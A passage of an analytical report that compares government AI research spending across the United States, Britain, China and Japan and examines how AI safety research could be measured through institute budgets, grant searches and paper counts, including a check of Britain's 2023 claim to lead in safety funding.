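| Without or with local government | $1.60–3.04bn | £143m–1.1bn | 1.6–58bn yuan | ¥37–785bn |
| Dollars at market rates | $1.6–3.0bn | $0.2–1.4bn | $0.2–8.6bn | $0.2–5.2bn |
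| Dollars at purchasing power | $1.6–3.0bn | $0.2–1.6bn | $0.5–17bn | $0.4–8.4bn |
| High figure divided by low | 1.9 | 8 | 38 | 21 |

The American column starts from NITRD's 2025 estimate. Removing defence leaves $3.34 billion, and removing AI-related education and computing infrastructure from the other categories leaves $3.04 billion. The low figure includes only projects that are mainly about AI.

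UK Research and Innovation's AI budget starts well below its four-year average. The £256 million for 2026–27 consists of £143 million for government priorities and a quarter of the four-year total for company support. The low figure excludes the company support. The high figure assumes that projects involving AI receive 15% of the agency's annual budget, excluding block grants. That share is the top of the range in the OECD's 2019 search, and it is generous because it probably counts whole awards even when only part of the work involves AI.

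The Chinese column uses Acharya and Arnold's estimate, raised in line with the national science budget up to 2025. The low figure uses the smaller AI shares that Colvin and colleagues found with the American definition, and counts only the central government's 32% of the money. The high figure includes local governments. Both figures depend on AI shares from 2018, so they may now be too low.

Japan's high figure includes the supplementary budget, while its low figure excludes both that budget and the ¥387.3 billion model programme. The table also omits the main budget's named lines for networks and supercomputers, because the British AI line excludes large-scale computing.

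The conversions use round market rates of $1.30 to the pound, 6.8 yuan to the dollar and ¥150 to the dollar. To adjust for purchasing power, the table multiplies the results by 1.1 for Britain, 2 for China and 1.6 for Japan. The Chinese multiplier follows from the OECD's totals, and the other two are rough assumptions. The table has no row for what grants cover, because the published totals aren't detailed enough to correct for it.

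The choice of what to count as AI research matters most. In China, the AI shares alone change the result by a factor of 12, compared with 3 for local government and 2 for purchasing power. In Britain, the wider definition more than quadruples the high figure. Japan's range depends mainly on whether the model programme is counted. Including it multiplies the research total in the main budget by 11. Annualising has a large effect on Britain's headline figure, but it is simple arithmetic once the yearly budget is public.

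### Whether such a wide range is any use

An estimate that China spends between $0.2 billion and $8.6 billion is too wide for a finance minister to use in setting a budget. Colvin and colleagues declined to give a national total for China for much the same reason. A range can also look more scientific than it is, because someone had to choose the assumptions behind each end.

But even a wide range can test many claims about spending, because the claims fall far outside it. South Korea's headline figure of $6.7 billion for 2026 is 60% higher than the American $4.2 billion, but only about $1.5 billion of the Korean figure is for R&D. Doubling that amount to adjust for Korea's lower prices would still leave it below the American total, so the headline figures give no reason to think that Korea spends more on AI research.

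Korea's proposal for next year, 4.1 trillion won, is about $2.8 billion at the same exchange rate, the same as the US request for 2026. This doesn't show that Korea has caught up with US spending, because both figures are proposals, and the US one comes from a president whose research cuts Congress had largely rejected.

To spend ten times the American $3.0 billion at market exchange rates, China's central and local governments would have to devote about a third of all their civilian research money to AI, which is very unlikely. At purchasing power parity, the share would be about a sixth. That is still more than the 13% that Acharya and Arnold found with their most generous keyword rule, so the claim remains doubtful, but it is not absurd if AI's share has grown since 2018.

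Comparisons between two countries can also be more precise than their separate ranges suggest. At market exchange rates, the ratio of American to British spending is 1.1 using America's low figure and Britain's high one, and 16 using America's high figure and Britain's low one. Both ratios mix a narrow definition in one country with a broad one in the other. Comparing the two low figures gives about 9, and comparing the two high figures gives about 2. The broad definitions still don't match exactly, but Britain's high figure counts whole awards, which makes its spending look larger relative to America's. The United States almost certainly spends more, probably at least twice as much.

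The ranges also show which missing records would be most valuable. If Japan's industry ministry published a yearly split of the ¥387.3 billion between research and computing, that would remove the largest source of uncertainty in the main budget. A better exchange rate would not narrow Japan's 21-fold range, because it would change both ends by the same proportion.

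## Counting safety research across countries

The choice of what to count as AI changed the estimate for China by a factor of 12. Anyone who counts safety research has to make that choice and then decide which AI research is about safety, which specialists often disagree about.

### What counts as safety research

A narrow definition of AI safety research covers work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. A broad definition adds robustness, fairness, privacy, security and trustworthiness.

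The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes research statistics with Georgetown University's CSET, uses a broad definition of AI safety research. It counts research on making AI systems work in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes explaining how a system reached its answer, removing unwanted bias and testing systems where people use them. ETO leaves out projects that use AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as crime or hacking, and most work on privacy.

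To test the definition, ETO had a second group of researchers independently label 256 articles. ETO's *Documentation* reports that the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time; labels assigned by coin toss would agree about half the time.

Chinese adds another difficulty, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The official English translation used "safety", although translations of some earlier documents had used "security", according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, translates the term as "Safety/Security".

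The Chinese term also covers subjects that few English speakers would call AI safety. China's testing guidance for chatbots deals with discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an essay from a security-linked think tank that lists developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk. But the term includes the narrower English meaning too. Concordia AI (2026) reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology.

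Here is how some invented projects might fare:

| Project | Narrow definition | ETO's definition | Could be called AI *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting whether a model hides its aims from testers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing racial bias from a credit-scoring system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model on patient records without exposing them | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Using AI to spot intruders in a power company's network | No | No | Yes |
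| Stopping a chatbot from discussing banned political topics | No | Unclear | Yes |

Searching Chinese grants for *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", and British grants for "safety" would compare different subjects. Searching the British grants for "safety or security" would make the results more comparable, but would also add many grants for ordinary cybersecurity.

English labels also change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a bill in Congress would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Anyone who tracks budget lines by name could conclude that both governments had stopped funding AI safety.

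### Budgets of government institutes

Institute budgets are the easiest evidence to find. Britain's AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, a figure that predates the October 2026 budget. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its work includes studying whether AI systems behave as intended and how people could control systems that don't.

Some of the £66 million pays for work outside R&D. The institute tests companies' models before release, advises ministers, and employs policy and operations staff. The Frascati rules don't count routine tests as R&D. The institute doesn't publish a split between R&D and other work, and dividing the money would be difficult because the same person may do research and routine tests in one week.

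Computing could distort the figure much more. The institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Leaving out computing makes its research look cheaper than it is, but counting the full £1.5 billion would greatly overstate its spending, because other researchers also use the facilities. The best solution would be to add the cost of the hours it uses, but the institute would have to publish its usage.

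The American centre is much smaller, and its budget illustrates the difference between money and proposals:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Money Congress provided for the centre in fiscal 2026 |
| $11.0 million | The starting point in the agency's own plans for fiscal 2027 |
| $28.0 million | The White House's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million a year | Amount a House bill would authorise for 2027 to 2032 |
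| $100 million a year | Amount in an amendment that its sponsor withdrew |

The bill would permit Congress to provide $20 million later, but wouldn't itself provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient but said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, and on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the spending bill.

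The $28.0 million request also covers more than safety research. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes plans for the centre to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, examine Chinese models and promote the worldwide adoption of American AI, but it doesn't give an amount for each.

The British institute's £66 million budget is about $89 million at October's exchange rate, nine times what Congress provided for the American centre. But the centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also does related work outside it. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter asking Congress for more money, puts NIST's AI research and measurement at $55 million in the previous budget, including the centre's $10 million. The British institute's budget is only 1.6 times that total. Neither ratio includes safety research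 that the National Science Foundation or DARPA pays for.

The sums other governments announced when they set up their institutes are harder to compare, because none is a current annual research budget. In 2024, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Australia announced A$29.9 million in 2025. Singapore gave the role to an existing S$50 million university centre for digital trust, whose work includes privacy.

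Japan and South Korea placed their AI safety institutes inside existing public bodies, so some of the institutes' costs may appear in those bodies' accounts. Japan's national AI budget includes ¥1.1 billion for making AI more trustworthy, but that figure also covers studies under its AI law. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so counting its budget as research spending would mostly add money spent on regulation.

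China had no national AI safety institute in 2024, although Beijing and Shanghai had set up local ones. In February 2025 a group of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members, which include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presumably pay for their safety research from their own budgets. A table of institute budgets would therefore put China at or near zero even if these members spent a lot on safety research.

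### One British package and three totals

The headline figure for "security" in the British government's October 2026 AI package depended on which measures people included.

| What is included | Total |
|---|---|
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| That, plus biosecurity (£165 million), a centre for finding weaknesses in infrastructure (£70 million) and the National Cyber Shield (£60 million) | £415 million |
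| The whole package | £621 million |

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the institute's £120 million, and Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) gives the biosecurity total. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) separates the security programmes from the rest. The headline of Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes roughly the whole amount as security funding, although the package includes £60 million for a state fund that invests in AI companies.

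ETO's definition would exclude most of the £415 million. Using AI to detect biological threats or find weak points in infrastructure makes people safer, but it isn't research into whether AI systems themselves are safe. Only the institute's £120 million clearly belongs under AI safety, and some of that will probably pay for testing.

The institute's annual budget would rise from £66 million to £186 million if the money is all for one year, or to £96 million if it is spread over four years.

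### Named grant programmes

Some governments also run grant programmes specifically for safety research. The programme documents usually give the total funding and describe the kind of research wanted, so they are good evidence of deliberate spending on safety research.

SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million Challenge Fund from Britain's AI Security Institute, with grants of up to £200,000. If every project received the maximum, the fund would support 25. An earlier programme on "systemic safety" had the same limit per project. A ministerial answer from October 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gives that limit just after a figure of over £1 billion for AI research at UKRI. The larger figure is a total and the smaller is the most that a single project could receive, so the ratio between them, about 1 to 5,000, doesn't measure safety's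 share of the spending.

The institute says its grants total more than £15 million. It says it can "mobilize" this money, which might include contributions from partners. It also says it wants to speed up research globally, and a grant to a laboratory in Toronto would count towards Britain's GBARD but not its GERD. The £15 million may also be part of the £66 million, so adding them could count some money twice.

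China's National Natural Science Foundation is an obvious place to look because it publishes its funding calls. *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026) summarizes one from early 2026, which offers modest grants for using AI in scientific fields such as fusion energy and the manufacture of biological products. The summary doesn't mention safety, but this is weak evidence about the foundation as a whole, because a call about AI in science is unlikely to include safety research.

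China clearly pays for some safety research. In 2024, Concordia AI counted 24 Chinese research groups with a leading author on at least three papers about frontier safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Most of the groups added that year were university laboratories. Their money could come from ordinary computer science grants, salaries or companies, none of which would appear in a list of safety programmes.

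Publication data suggest that such a list can miss much of the research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, looked for links between safety papers and a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers overall, and for 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026 alone. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of affiliations, and the list was not limited to public funders. Still, most safety papers apparently come from researchers outside the organisations most likely to be listed.

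### Searching grants for a rare subject

A text search could find safety research in ordinary grants, but it would need a classifier built for the purpose, because false matches are a much bigger problem when the subject is rare.

Suppose that 0.2% of a country's public research money goes to AI safety. The classifier finds 80% of it, but also wrongly includes 1% of all other research. With the same formula as for AI, the measured share is

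m = (80% × 0.2%) + (1% × 99.8%) = 0.16% + 0.998% ≈ 1.16%

The measured share for safety research is nearly six times the true share of 0.2%, and only about 14% of the money counted is for safety research. The same error rates would distort the figure for AI as a whole much less. If its true share were 10%, the measured share would be 8.9%. The safety figure is less accurate because the 1% error is five times the true share.

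| Other research wrongly included | Measured share | Measured share divided by true share | Part of the result that is really safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16% | 5.8 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 1.3 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.85 | 94% |

Small differences in the classifier's error rate between countries also matter more. If the classifier wrongly included 0.5% of other research in a second country with the same true share, that country's measured share would be 0.66%. The first country would appear to spend almost twice as much on safety.

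False matches can also hide most of a change in safety research's share over time. If the first country doubled that share to 0.4%, the measured share would rise by only 14%, from 1.16% to 1.32%. Following one funder over time was the most reliable use of these searches for AI as a whole, but it is less reliable for safety research.

Showing that a classifier is good enough takes a lot of reading. Suppose checkers read 300 projects unrelated to safety and find that the classifier rejected all of them. If its true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The checkers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 projects without an error.

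A better approach is to have the classifier flag projects liberally and then have people read every project it flags. In a database of 100,000 equally large projects with the shares above, 200 would be about safety. The classifier would find 160 of them and wrongly flag 998 others. A small team could read all 1,158 abstracts and remove the false matches. The estimated safety share would then be 0.16%, which is a fifth too low but much more accurate than 1.16%. The readers would first have to agree on a definition of safety research, and they should occasionally check rejected projects to see how many the classifier missed.

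Searching for safety research only among projects already labelled as AI leaves fewer projects to read but misses more safety projects. If the AI search finds 80% of safety projects and the safety classifier finds 80% of those, the two steps together find 64%.

### Counting papers by country

Publication records cover more countries than grant records do. ETO uses one model to find AI papers and another to find those about safety, then counts papers by the countries where their authors work. A paper with authors in Germany and Canada counts once for each country.

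| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of highly cited safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 4% |

These figures come from ETO's Research Almanac. They rank countries very differently than institute budgets do. The United States has almost five times as many safety papers as Britain, but the British institute has about nine times the budget of its American counterpart. This is possible because American universities and companies do most of their safety research outside the government centre.

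ETO covers only papers with an English title or abstract. It warns that its collection lacks many Chinese publications, so China's count of 6,772 is probably too low. The size of the undercount is hard to estimate, because research published only in Chinese may be about content control or data security more often than about the subjects ETO counts.

The data on authors' employers also affect the ranking. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, found about 45,000 safety papers, 30% of them with American authors. That is about 13,500 American papers, more than the 11,829 in the newer figures for 2019 to 2024. The most likely explanation is that ETO changed how it identifies authors' institutions, an improvement described in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. A real decline can't explain the difference, because the newer period replaces an early year, which had few papers,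 with a recent one. Someone comparing the two releases would think that America's share had fallen from 30% to 21% in a year.

The safety classifier also makes mistakes. In ETO's tests, it found 79.8% of the safety papers, and 73.1% of the papers it labelled as safety were labelled correctly. Correcting for both error rates would reduce the count from 45,000 to about 41,000 (45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798). But some of the test papers came from conferences and workshops where safety is a common topic, so false matches may be more frequent in the full collection. The classifier labelled about 2% of all AI papers as safety. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the non-safety papers, about half of its matches would be false, and the true share would be about 1.3% after adding the safety papers it missed.

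A narrower definition of safety research produces much smaller numbers for the same country. Concordia AI's database of frontier safety papers from Chinese institutions had about 18 a month in 2024, or roughly 216 for the year, up from about 7 a month in 2023. ETO's broader count for China averages more than 1,100 a year, and its 2024 figure must be well above that because the numbers grew so fast. Frontier safety is therefore probably less than a fifth of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research.

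But a narrower definition can produce a larger percentage. The 2026 conference study used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness, truthfulness and general explainability. It classified 4.2% of the papers as safety, about twice ETO's share. The figure was 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, with that year's third conference still to come. Leading machine learning conferences evidently attract more safety research than the rest of the AI literature, which includes applications in fields such as farming and medicine.

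That study's category is still fairly wide. Its largest topic, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), had 657 papers, while deception by AI systems had 34 and methods for controlling untrustworthy systems had 9. A government measuring how much its researchers work on loss of control would get a different answer depending on which of these groupings it counted.

Above all, a count of papers doesn't show who paid for them. Six American companies in ETO's top ten appear on a combined 1,331 papers, equal to up to 11% of the American total. The conference study found 120 papers that thanked Open Philanthropy, a private funder. A government institute that tests a model and gives the results only to ministers may spend millions without adding a paper to the count.

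### How the denominator changes the share

Governments often express safety spending as a share of AI spending. This can make large and small countries easier to compare, but the share depends on which AI total they use.

Suppose a country spends £60 million a year on safety research. It spends £400 million on programmes aimed at AI, and a search of grant descriptions finds £1.16 billion of AI-related projects. Its total public research budget is £20 billion.

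| Denominator | Safety's share |
|---|---|
| £400 million of targeted AI funding | 15% |
| £1.16 billion of AI-related grants | About 5% |
| £20 billion of all public research | 0.3% |

All three percentages describe the same £60 million. A minister who wants to show commitment can quote 15%, and a campaigner who wants more money can quote 5% or 0.3%.

Suppose a neighbouring country spends £80 million on safety and has the same £1.16 billion of AI-related grants. It reports a safety share of 7%, which looks like neglect next to the first country's 15%, although the neighbour spends a third more on safety.

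The total must also include the £60 million for the result to be a true share. The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, isn't part of UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI. If the invented country keeps its accounts the same way, the safety share is 60 / (400 + 60), or 13%.

### Britain's claim to lead the world in 2023

The best-known comparison of government spending on AI safety came from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. In June 2023, he said that £100 million for an expert taskforce meant that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). In October, he said that Britain had already invested the £100 million, "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

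Neither speech included a figure for another country. The £100 million was also for more than safety. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release from April, the taskforce was to invest the money in infrastructure for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and in procurement for public services. It also aimed to build national capability, encourage adoption across the economy, and make the models safe and reliable, but the government gave no separate amount for this last aim.

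The emphasis shifted over the following months. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research" and also seize the technology's opportunities. The taskforce's work may have moved towards safety too, and by October Sunak had announced a safety institute. But buying AI for public services isn't safety research, and a change in how the government described the £100 million doesn't show how the taskforce spent it.

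The government called the £100 million "initial start-up funding" and didn't say how many years it covered. The taskforce is unlikely to have spent all of it in the six months after the April announcement, so "invested" probably meant "committed".

Whether the claim was true under a broad definition depends heavily on the missing period. The United States had a budget of $2,237 million for work mainly on AI in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. That total includes research on weaknesses specific to AI systems. If all of the £100 million was for safety, this is how much of the American budget would have had to go to safety to match it, at the exchange rate of October 2026:

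| Period covered by the £100 million | British spending per year | Share of the US budget needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $134 million | 6.0% |
| Two years | $67 million | 3.0% |
| Four years | $34 million | 1.5% |

ETO put safety at about 2% of AI papers worldwide. If the American government spent the same share of its AI research money on safety, Britain would have been ahead if its £100 million covered one or two years and behind if it covered four. If only half of the £100 million was for safety, the share America needed to match it would halve, and America would be ahead even over two years. Papers are a rough guide to spending, so this comparison can't establish which country spent more, but it shows that the claim needed evidence about American grants, which the speeches didn't include.

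A narrow definition helps Britain, because it would exclude much of the American research. Comparing only dedicated government bodies also helps Britain, since the American institute did not yet exist when Sunak spoke. But the October version compared countries instead of governments, so taken literally, it would include what American companies spent on making their own models safe.

The evidence supported the weaker claim that Britain had committed £100 million, a large sum for a single government body in the field, to a taskforce that would work on both AI safety and adoption. If officials had checked other countries' announcements, they could have added that they knew of no larger sum.

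Later British claims are about ability more than money. DSIT, the science department at the time, wrote in its annual report for 2025–26 that the AI Security Institute was "the leading government capability in the world" for AI safety and security research. The report lists tests of more than 30 advanced models among the institute's achievements. The institute's budget supports a claim that Britain has a much larger dedicated body than the United States. It doesn't show that the British government pays for more safety research, because much of the American work is funded through ordinary grants that nobody has added up.
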